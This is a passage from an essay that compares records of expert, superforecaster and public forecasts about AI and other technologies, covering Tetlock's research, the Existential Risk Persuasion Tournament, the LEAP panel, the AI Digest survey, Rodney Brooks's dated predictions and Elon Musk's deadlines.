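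One possible explanation is that nuclear programs need equipment and materials that take years to assemble, and experts can recognize the signs. If so, specialists in a new technology should do best on questions that depend on slow, visible steps like building factories. They may have less of an advantage in predicting how the public will react or which companies will survive.

A specialist who turns to a new technology may apply a big idea from the old one. For example, someone who studied crypto closely may have concluded that new technologies are mostly vehicles for speculation, which could be right about crypto but misleading about AI. Learning more about AI won't necessarily correct the mistake, because Tetlock's hedgehogs forecast worst on subjects they knew well. An AI researcher with a single theory of how progress happens runs the same risk, and being an insider doesn't prevent overconfidence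 about the distant future.

### Objections to the findings

The economist Bryan Caplan, who admires the book, argues in *Tackling Tetlock* that its questions made experts look worse than they are by leaving out easy cases on which they would have done well. He is partly right, because a test made up of hard questions can't show everything experts know that the public doesn't. But easy questions don't help distinguish better experts from worse ones. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, it took no special skill to see that Pakistan was more likely to build nuclear weapons than Iceland. The Good Judgment Project's tournament likewise used questions for which a reasonable answer was between 10 and 90 percent. Caplan's objection is a good reason not to dismiss experts as a group, but it does little to undermine the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs.

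Another economist, John Cochrane, defended hedgehogs by arguing that they are good at conditional forecasts, such as how much the economy will grow if the government passes a large stimulus. Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011) summarizes this argument and his view that nobody can do well at the unconditional forecasts Tetlock studied. Tetlock and Dan Gardner replied in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), also in Cato Unbound, that the book or a later symposium had already considered each of Cochrane's defenses. Cochrane's claim is difficult to test because nobody can score a forecast about a stimulus that the government never passes. Still, an expert who understands what a policy would do can be worth consulting even if they can't predict whether it will happen.

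Hedgehogs may also be useful to other forecasters. Kokotajlo reports Tetlock's view that they do the deep thinking needed to build detailed theories, which foxes can evaluate and combine. Tschoegl, who spent six years forecasting the Japanese economy for a bank, noticed that his clients consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. He and Armstrong suggest, as a rule of thumb, consulting four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then averaging the six forecasts and checking how far apart they are. On this account, hedgehogs should keep their unusual views, because one who moves toward the consensus adds nothing new.

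This defense explains why hedgehogs are worth hearing, but it makes their successes weaker evidence of skill. Tschoegl and Armstrong expect hedgehogs to be wrong much of the time and occasionally very right, so a dramatic success is unsurprising.

Tetlock studied politics and economics, which is the most serious limitation of his research for anyone interested in AI. His explanation of why hedgehogs fail doesn't depend on anything specific to politics, so it could plausibly apply to technology. However, the contrast between nuclear weapons and borders shows that the value of expertise can differ even between two political topics. And when a technology follows a steady trend, someone who holds firmly to one correct idea, such as that computing will keep getting cheaper, might forecast it well.

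### What later tournaments found about thinking style

Later research found much weaker links between thinking style and accuracy. The table shows correlations that Atanasov and Himmelstein collected or calculated, with signs set so that positive numbers mean better forecasting. Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to look for and accept evidence against one's own beliefs.

| Measure | Forecasters | Correlation with better forecasting |
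|---|---|---|
| Fox rather than hedgehog | Tetlock's experts | 0.30 or 0.35 (calibration only) |
| Fox rather than hedgehog, one question | Good Judgment Project | 0.09 |
| Fox rather than hedgehog, ten questions | Good Judgment Project | 0.08 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Good Judgment Project | 0.10 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Hybrid Forecasting Competition, volunteers | 0.15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Hybrid Forecasting Competition, paid workers | 0.00 |

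Neither of the later correlations for foxes was statistically significant. Need for closure, a preference for firm answers over uncertainty, was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

Poor measurement explains part of the drop. The ten-question scale had an internal consistency of only 0.31. Correcting for this, and for luck in the accuracy scores, raises the correlation from 0.08 to about 0.17, which is still about half of Tetlock's uncorrected figure.

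Tetlock's correlation also isn't directly comparable with the later ones, because his is with calibration and theirs are with overall accuracy. In the Good Judgment Project, most forecasters were fairly well calibrated, and the best stood out mainly for their discrimination, the ability to tell which events will happen and which won't. A fox's caution prevents extreme probabilities, so it may help more with calibration than with discrimination. The volunteers may also have been more alike. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that a tournament open only to people with very high IQs would show little correlation between IQ and accuracy. Similarly, people who sign up to have hundreds of their forecasts scored may mostly be foxes.

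The way forecasters revised their forecasts was much stronger evidence of skill than their claims to be open-minded. In the Good Judgment Project, people who revised in small steps on one set of questions tended to be more accurate on another set, with a correlation of 0.45. For frequent revision, the correlation was 0.32.

Too much open-mindedness can also make forecasts less accurate. Tetlock had some of the experts work through detailed scenarios. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the exercise left the hedgehogs' scores unchanged but made the foxes' worse, because they gave too much weight to unlikely possibilities. Tschoegl and Armstrong add that Tetlock could get more foxes than hedgehogs to give probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent. Each scenario made its own outcome seem more likely, and the foxes failed to lower the probabilities of the other outcomes to match. A commentator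 who takes every AI scenario seriously could make the same mistake.

### Can a reader tell from someone's writing?

Readers can't give most public commentators a questionnaire, so they have to judge them from articles and interviews. In the debate introduced by Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Gardner and Tetlock say that foxes tend to use words like "however", which introduce a complication, while hedgehogs prefer words like "moreover", which add support. In Tetlock's data, experts who wrote in a more balanced way were less overconfident, with a correlation of about 0.37. Of two experts, the one who writes in a more balanced way has about a 62 percent chance of being less overconfident, again assuming a bell curve.

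In later tournaments, forecasts tended to be more accurate when their explanations weighed opposing considerations (correlations of 0.20 and 0.28) or compared the situation with a class of similar cases (0.18 and 0.32). Forecasts tended to be less accurate when forecasters wrote more about the future. A reader could therefore check whether a commentator who predicts an AI crash discusses how often earlier investment booms ended in a crash and mentions any that didn't.

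Cautious wording is a less dependable clue. It was more common among the most accurate users of Good Judgment Open, but Atanasov and Himmelstein note that it was associated with lower accuracy in statements about company earnings. An analyst who sounds unsure may be sensibly cautious or may lack information.

The forecasters in the tournaments wrote their explanations to support specific predictions, whereas a newspaper columnist may leave out doubts to make a stronger case or because an editor wanted a shorter piece. Someone who thinks like a fox can therefore write like a hedgehog. A writer can also add a few "howevers" without letting them affect the conclusion. A single essay is too little evidence to classify anyone, especially since even a questionnaire designed for the purpose classified people poorly. Several years of someone's writing are more useful, because they show whether the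 author changed their predictions as events unfolded or kept the same conclusion and found new reasons for it.

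## How did forecasters with proven records do on AI?

Superforecasters earned their records mostly on political and economic questions that closed within a year. Since 2022, researchers have also asked them about AI, alongside people who study it professionally. Several of those forecasts can now be checked against outcomes to see how well the superforecasters' records carried over to AI.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

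The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another with written arguments. According to a post that Williams wrote with the institute, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Another of the institute's posts reverses the numbers, but the groups were so close in size that this makes little difference.

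By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The table shows the probability each group had given to four AI results that later occurred. Its figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Three of the results are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The fourth is AI systems' gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

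| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts were closer on all four, but neither group did well. If these were yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score would be about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58, compared with 0.25 for someone who answered 50 percent each time. That comparison is a little harsh, because the table uses the benchmark scores AI systems actually reached, and nobody in 2022 knew to ask about those scores.

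The four misses are also weaker evidence than they look, because they probably share a cause. Anyone who underestimated how fast large language models would improve was likely to miss all four. If the questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two groups' probabilities, and the results would favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If all four misses reflect a single surprise, the figure is closer to 3 to 1, the typical ratio on one question.

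An earlier series of contests showed the same pattern. From 2021 to 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on benchmarks, including MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress. The superforecasters, who took part through the forecasting company Hypermind, were furthest off. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Steinhardt and the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, made the best calibrated forecasts.

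The experts in the 2022 tournament may not have known much about machine learning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part. He didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. If his impression was right, the experts may have done better because they already believed that AI would matter, not because they understood how the systems worked.

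### The same forecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

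This time the superforecasters were closer on both questions. They expected less progress than the experts did on all six technology questions described here, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Someone who had used the climate questions to decide which group to trust about AI would have picked the less accurate group.

Six questions are too few to establish a general rule, especially since the institute highlighted them because the results were surprising. But they are a real example of the problem shown by the invented skeptic and booster, whose ranking flipped when the technology changed.

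Superforecasters earned their records in tournaments where they may have learned to expect slow change. On questions that close within months, it is often safest to assume that little will change. This habit works well for forecasting governments and borders, and apparently the price of hydrogen, but badly for a technology that improves a great deal in three years.

### Why the groups' overall scores were equal

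Despite the differences on AI, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts' scores here covered questions in their own fields, where they should have had the greatest advantage.

The four AI questions in the table were too few to change the overall result much. On the rough Brier scores above, the experts led by an average of about 0.24 on those questions, which is 0.025 when spread over all 38. The superforecasters could have offset that by scoring 0.03 better on each of the other 34.

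Many of the other questions did little to separate good forecasters from mediocre ones because they were about unlikely events, such as uses of particular weapons, that didn't happen. A forecaster who gives such an event a 2 percent chance scores 0.0004, and one who gives it 5 percent scores 0.0025. The scores barely differ, even though the first forecast may reflect much better judgment.

This also helps to explain why individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the unlikely events and partly to slow-moving quantities whose trends persisted. The no-change rule would have missed every AI advance in the table, so it must have made up for those errors elsewhere.

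Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. Weak evidence suggests it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

The tournament provides some evidence that skill carries over. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. The superforecasters had qualified by forecasting world affairs, yet they did as well as specialists on questions about energy, weapons and computing. However, the participants had incentives to be accurate and months to discuss their forecasts, while the public only answered a survey, so skill may account for just part of the gap.

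### What short-run accuracy revealed about extinction risk

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. Participants' long-run forecasts differed sharply. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, most of all about AI. Four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely changed either group's views.

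The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy therefore did not settle the disagreement, and relying on only the most accurate participants would have changed the tournament's risk estimates very little.

The correlation does not show whether good short-run forecasters are better than others at judging long-run risks, because it is with people's beliefs about 2100, and nobody yet knows which beliefs are correct. Better forecasters could be closer to the truth even if the correlation were exactly zero. For example, if the true risk were in the middle of the participants' estimates, skilled forecasters would cluster around it and unskilled ones would miss in both directions, but the two groups would have the same average.

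The comparison could also have missed a modest relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If half the variation in short-run scores were due to luck, a true correlation of 0.20 between skill and beliefs about risk would be measured as only 0.14. The scores could easily contain that much luck, because they depend partly on events almost everyone thought unlikely.

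The superforecasters' errors on AI benchmarks have some bearing on their estimates of AI risk. A forecaster who thought the risk was low because progress would be slow now has a reason to raise that estimate. The errors matter less for a forecaster who expected powerful systems but thought people could control them.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that asks the same people about AI over several years. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, and the panel pays participants partly according to their accuracy. Its choice of experts largely avoids the problem McCluskey described.

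In the first three surveys, the superforecasters and experts mostly agreed. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. Both groups expected much less progress than the leaders of AI companies did, several of whom had predicted human-level AI or better between 2026 and 2029. The average expert gave a 23 percent chance that by 2030 the world would look most like the panel's "rapid" scenario, and a 28 percent chance that AI would have stayed close to its 2025 abilities.

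Several of these forecasts were soon out of date. The median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, and only 23 percent of the experts expected a score of at least 90 percent by then. The best score had reached 94 percent by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

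Progress on a difficult programming test overtook the forecasts even faster. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The experts were wrong by several years, but a reader noted in a comment that this subset had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant solving five. If the model had solved three fewer, its score would have almost matched the forecast for 2026.

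The panel also forecast the length of the longest software tasks that an AI system could complete with 80 percent success, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The evaluation organization METR publishes these time horizons. (Its horizons at 50 percent success are longer and not comparable.) The 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. In late April and early May 2026, the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The horizon had risen in three weeks by nearly as much as the panel expected in eight months.

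Todd, a member of the panel, compared its forecasts with outcomes in October 2026 and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a full year) to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion by July. Todd also found that most forecasters had correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by the time of the comparison. The comparison is informal and covers only some of the questions.

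### The question about a Millennium Prize problem

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved when the survey began. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked the panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, another. In August and September 2025, the experts' median forecast was 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

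In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. A 10 percent forecast for an event that happens has a squared gap of 0.81. The superforecasters' forecasts were so close to the experts' that their proven records gave them no visible advantage on this question. Technical expertise gave no visible advantage either. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054.

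Forecasts varied far more between individuals than between groups. A quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance of a solution by 2030, while another quarter gave no more than 10 percent. Those who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems with a team of mathematicians. They also pointed to rapid gains on mathematical tests. Many who gave low probabilities relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years, or thought that language models could not produce the new ideas such a proof would need.

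The base rate was a reasonable starting point, but it described how often human mathematicians had solved these problems. The forecasters also had to judge whether AI would make that history irrelevant. Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, and that habit could easily mislead them here.

Some forecasters gave low probabilities for a different reason. The prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award. If the panel's scoring depends on the award, the answer for 2027 would be no even though the solution appeared in 2026. Forecasters who gave low probabilities because of the rule would then score well, and so would those who thought AI couldn't do the mathematics.

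### How the forecasters changed their minds

In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question from its first survey about how important AI would be by 2040. On the question's ten-point scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The results below cover people who answered both times.

| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
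|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. But across both groups, 74 percent of people stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15 percent raised it by more than that and 11 percent lowered it by more than that.

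Readiness to revise was one of the better signs of skill in the Good Judgment Project, so the superforecasters deserve some credit for the change. But repeated revisions in the same direction can mean a forecaster is reacting too slowly. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now, so upward and downward revisions should roughly balance over many questions. One upward revision on one question is not concerning by itself, but this one looks more like a slow reaction because it followed the superforecasters' low forecasts in Steinhardt's contests and the 2022 tournament.

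By 2026, superforecasters no longer always expected slower progress than experts. In the spring survey, the superforecasters' median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with an 80 percent success rate was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. For artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a competitive cost, the superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Discounting superforecasters' current views because they were too cautious in 2022 could therefore introduce a new error.

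Superforecasters were also the most bullish group about AI's progress in forecasting, a subject they knew well. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that standard by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. The institute's July 2026 announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that AI systems had probably caught up. All three groups seem to have been too cautious, but the superforecasters were closest. They were arguably the domain experts on this question, so their better forecast may reflect knowledge of forecasting more than any general skill.

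### The AI Digest survey for 2025

People who follow AI closely did better on some short-range questions. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people responded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as fairly junior. Seventy-three percent had some experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Some had strong forecasting records, but the organizers had not selected the group for accuracy.

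| Measure | Latest value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
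| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks. It was too low on Cybench, by 20 points, and on OSWorld, but too high on SWE-bench Verified. About two-thirds of the forecasters had the benefit of answering after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had unexpectedly raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent.

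Even so, the typical AI Digest respondent was more accurate about FrontierMath than most of the LEAP panel. Todd answered LEAP's question in August 2025, months after the AI Digest survey had closed, and predicted 32 percent for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. The typical AI Digest respondent had correctly predicted 40 percent for the end of 2025. Familiarity with recent AI progress seems to have helped more on this question than a superforecaster's record or an expert's credentials did. It could also be that the survey attracted people who expect fast progress and that progress happened to be fast in 2025.

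Their familiarity with the technology was less useful for predicting its effects. They underestimated the companies' annualized revenue by almost half and expected public concern to rise much more than it did. The survey's starting figure for revenue was partly out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only some of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling from the correct end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion would have brought it to only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8 times. The respondents' accuracy about what AI systems could do was therefore a poor guide to their accuracy about what customers would pay, even within one technology and over a single year.

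The survey also didn't show whose view of the longer term was better. People who expected human-level machine intelligence after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about how much those scores mean. One may think that an AI system with a high score is close to replacing researchers, while the other sees many abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure.

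Similarly, Murphy and colleagues found that, among members of the public on the LEAP panel, those with high accuracy in other studies did not systematically expect more or less AI progress than those with low accuracy. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that the AI Digest group's success in forecasting benchmarks would "naively" indicate that human-level machine intelligence is on track for 2030, the group's median date. But the respondents who expected it after 2030 had forecast just as accurately, so the same reasoning would support their later dates too.

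## What do one forecaster's scores look like across several technologies?

Tournaments and surveys mostly compare groups, but arguments about AI are usually about individuals. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) is one of very few people who have published dated predictions about several technologies and then graded them all. On January 1, 2018, he posted predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks had worked in AI and robotics for decades, co-founding iRobot and directing MIT's AI laboratory, but describes himself as a fan of spaceflight since childhood.

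### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than" some year. For example, he wrote that electric cars would reach 30 percent of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Some have a deadline instead, and a few have both, such as his prediction that capable robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 but by 2040. For the least likely ideas he wrote "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

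Brooks based the dates on how much of a technology already existed. If nobody had demonstrated something in a laboratory, he assumed it was a long way off. If companies already sold something similar on a large scale, it could come fairly soon, though people might be slow to adopt it. He gave the example of IPv6, a newer internet addressing system that engineers defined in 1996. His method would have predicted universal use by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 IPv6 carried between 2 and 20 percent of traffic, depending on the type.

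The table counts each date separately. Its last two columns follow Brooks's mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. "Earliest dates" include "not in my lifetime".

| Field | Earliest dates | Deadlines | Settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving, electric and flying cars | 18 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| AI and robotics | 14 | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| Spaceflight | 10 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
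| **Total** | **42** | **11** | **34** | **19** |

Brooks's predictions seemed gloomy in 2018, but in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) he concluded that they had held up pretty well and were a little too optimistic overall. Some Twitter users called him a pessimist about electric cars, yet those cars made up less than 8.5 percent of US sales in 2025. He expected no robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028, and none is close. He expected no cargo on Mars before 2026, four years later than SpaceX's own date, but SpaceX has not launched any. He now doubts that anyone will land there before 2040.

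Brooks therefore made the same kind of error in all three fields. He expected slower progress than the companies did, but progress was even slower than he predicted. This suggests that a forecaster's bias about timing can carry over from one technology to another. However, electric cars, care robots and Mars rockets are all expensive machines that companies have to build and test, so we may not be able to infer much from them about his bias on software.

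### Why "no earlier than" suits a cautious forecaster

A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is right whether the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. The forecaster isn't penalized for being too optimistic, so anyone who expects delays can build up a good record without knowing how long the delays will last.

Suppose a technology has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, starting in 2018. The chance that it doesn't arrive in the first three years is 0.95³, or about 86 percent. A forecaster who says "no earlier than 2021" therefore has about an 86 percent chance of being right, while one who says "by the end of 2020" has about a 14 percent chance, even if both have the same beliefs about the technology. Neither has stated a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check their calibration.

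Brooks's results differ between earliest dates and deadlines. In mid-2026 he scored seven of his dated predictions early. All six earliest dates held, but the one deadline was too optimistic. He had predicted that space tourism companies would be making more than one short flight a week by 2026. His four spaceflight deadlines are a better test than his earliest dates because delays could prove them wrong. Companies met two of them. A private company took people to the edge of space in 2018, and SpaceX put people into orbit in 2020, a year before his deadline. But he expected a second American company to put a crew into orbit by 2022, and Boeing didn't do it until June 2024.

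Brooks's AI deadlines are less informative. For example, he gave 2017 as the deadline for academics to start discussing the limits of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, but noted at the time that they were already doing so.

"No earlier than" predictions carry some risk, and later dates are riskier because the event has more time to happen first. Brooks said that no robot would seem as intelligent and faithful as a dog before 2048, which gives engineers thirty years to prove him wrong. The predictions whose dates have already arrived were the safer ones. The later ones have held for more than eight years, with one disputed exception, but most of the time in which they could fail is still ahead.

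Brooks's dates also look better when compared with those of company executives. He lists 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. By January 2026, 18 of them had come due, and none had come true. Someone choosing between the two sets of dates in 2018 should have chosen Brooks's, but this only shows that he was more accurate than a group of unusually optimistic forecasters with products to sell.

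### Falcon 9, language models and Waymo

Three developments moved faster, or arguably faster, than Brooks expected. The clearest is Falcon 9, SpaceX's reusable rocket. It had flown 46 times in the eight years before his predictions, and by January 2026 the total was 582, with one failed booster. Brooks calls this growth very surprising. In 2018 he listed reusable rockets among the "easy" technologies because engineers had decades of experience with similar machines, but he didn't foresee nearly this many launches.

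The surprise doesn't count against his score, because he had made no specific prediction about Falcon 9. His predictions about the larger SpaceX rocket now called Starship turned out to be too optimistic. A complete list of someone's predictions can therefore leave out their biggest surprises, even when they grade every item honestly.

Brooks's record on language models is mixed. He predicted that AI's "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers on it. He counts this as correct, since large language models took off in 2023 and grew out of a 2017 paper. But he admits he had no idea it would be language models. At the start of 2023, after ChatGPT's release, he still thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

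A stricter grader could mark the prediction wrong, because language models are a form of deep learning. Brooks got the timing right, and he had a good reason for it, since major ideas in AI usually develop for years before they become famous. He showed much less foresight about what AI would be able to do. In the same 2018 post he wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly do all sorts of things, and that AI would offer only "point solutions" for a long time. That description fits robot vacuum cleaners better than a chatbot that can write code, translate and answer questions about law. He never graded the statement because it had no date.

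In a 2018 reply to a reader, Brooks argued that cell phones could spread faster than driverless cars because the phones could work alongside older systems, while the cars would compete with everyone else for space in the street. Language models are more like cell phones, because people can use them on devices they already own. Brooks also warns in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people make bad predictions when they confuse the speed of research with the speed of deployment. His good record on slow physical technologies is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI software will improve or spread.

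The most disputed case is Waymo, Google's robotaxi company. Brooks predicted that before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let people choose where to get in and out. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like this. Rather than mark the prediction wrong, he created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for cases where companies seem to have delivered what they promised but people are still helping behind the scenes.

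Brooks's main argument is that Waymo's cars request help from remote workers. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights that the workers fell behind and the cars blocked intersections. Brooks adds that the cars often change his pickup or drop-off location. A Waymo spokesman told Hiltzik (2026), a columnist for the Los Angeles Times, that the remote workers choose among possible paths but cannot drive the car, and that the car's software always stays in control.

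Brooks had already partly settled the question in his first review, *Predictions Scorecard* (2019), where he defined "driverless" as having no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". That clearly excludes a person steering from an office, but it is less clear whether it excludes a person who responds to queries from the car. A reader in an online discussion of *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) complained that probably nothing Waymo did would meet Brooks's standard. Another thought a credible scorecard should be on an independent site such as Metaculus.

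By mid-2026 Brooks was using a looser standard for a different prediction, that such taxis would not be in 50 large US cities before 2028. He agreed to count services like Waymo's, which operated in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. These services will almost certainly miss 50, so counting them is very unlikely to hurt his score on this prediction. Under the same standard, his 2032 prediction would probably have failed about eight years early. Most of his other results on cars would be unaffected, but the 2032 prediction matters more than most of them for judging whether he underestimates AI.

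### The bitcoin prediction Brooks withheld

Brooks almost included cryptocurrency in his 2018 list. Bitcoin had traded above $14,000 the day before, which seemed insane to him, and he considered predicting when it would fall to $200. He left the prediction out because he had no experience with crypto prices and the market already made no sense to him. He calls this a wise decision. He also turned down a reader's request for predictions about energy, saying he wrote only about subjects he had some expertise in.

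If Brooks had published the bitcoin prediction and it had failed, critics of his views on AI would probably still be quoting it, although it would have been poor evidence about his judgment of robots. His decision to withhold it may be better evidence, because he seems to have recognized a subject where his knowledge would not help. Tetlock's experts were bad at telling where theirs would.

Brooks's scorecard can help us compare his results in three fields he follows closely, but we can't use it to judge whether his accuracy would carry over to a field that is new to him. The same limit applies to the record of any forecaster who predicts only what they know.

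### Elon Musk's deadlines

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, makes the opposite kind of prediction. He usually says something will happen by a certain date, so any delay makes him wrong. Greenberg and M. collected 43 of his predictions from social media, news stories and interviews for *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?* They kept only those with a stated or implied deadline that had passed, and left out trivial predictions and ones Musk could easily make come true himself.

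| Subject | Predictions | True on time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla or automotive | 17 | 2 | 12% |
| SpaceX | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Society | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Neuralink (brain implants) | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| AI | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| All others | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **43** | **7** | **16%** |

The difference between cars and rockets is too small to mean much. One more correct prediction would have raised his share of correct car predictions from 12 to 18 percent. The automotive group also mixes self-driving with other predictions about Tesla, so self-driving has no separate score. The single AI prediction gives almost no information about his accuracy on AI.

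The evidence that Musk is overconfident in general is much stronger. In 2024 he wrote that he aims for dates he has a 50 percent chance of meeting, so that half of his predictions come true early and half late. If he had succeeded, about 21 of the 43 would have come true on time, but only 7 did. Bad luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap, although several of the predictions may have failed for the same reason. Journalists may also have reported his failures more often than his successes. Greenberg and M. searched in several ways to reduce this bias and asked readers for missing predictions, which barely changed the result.

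Musk's optimism about dates seems to carry over between cars and rockets. But in both fields, he was mostly predicting when his own companies would finish something. His public deadlines may be partly meant to motivate employees or attract customers, though he says they are honest estimates. When another company will build human-level AI is a different kind of question.

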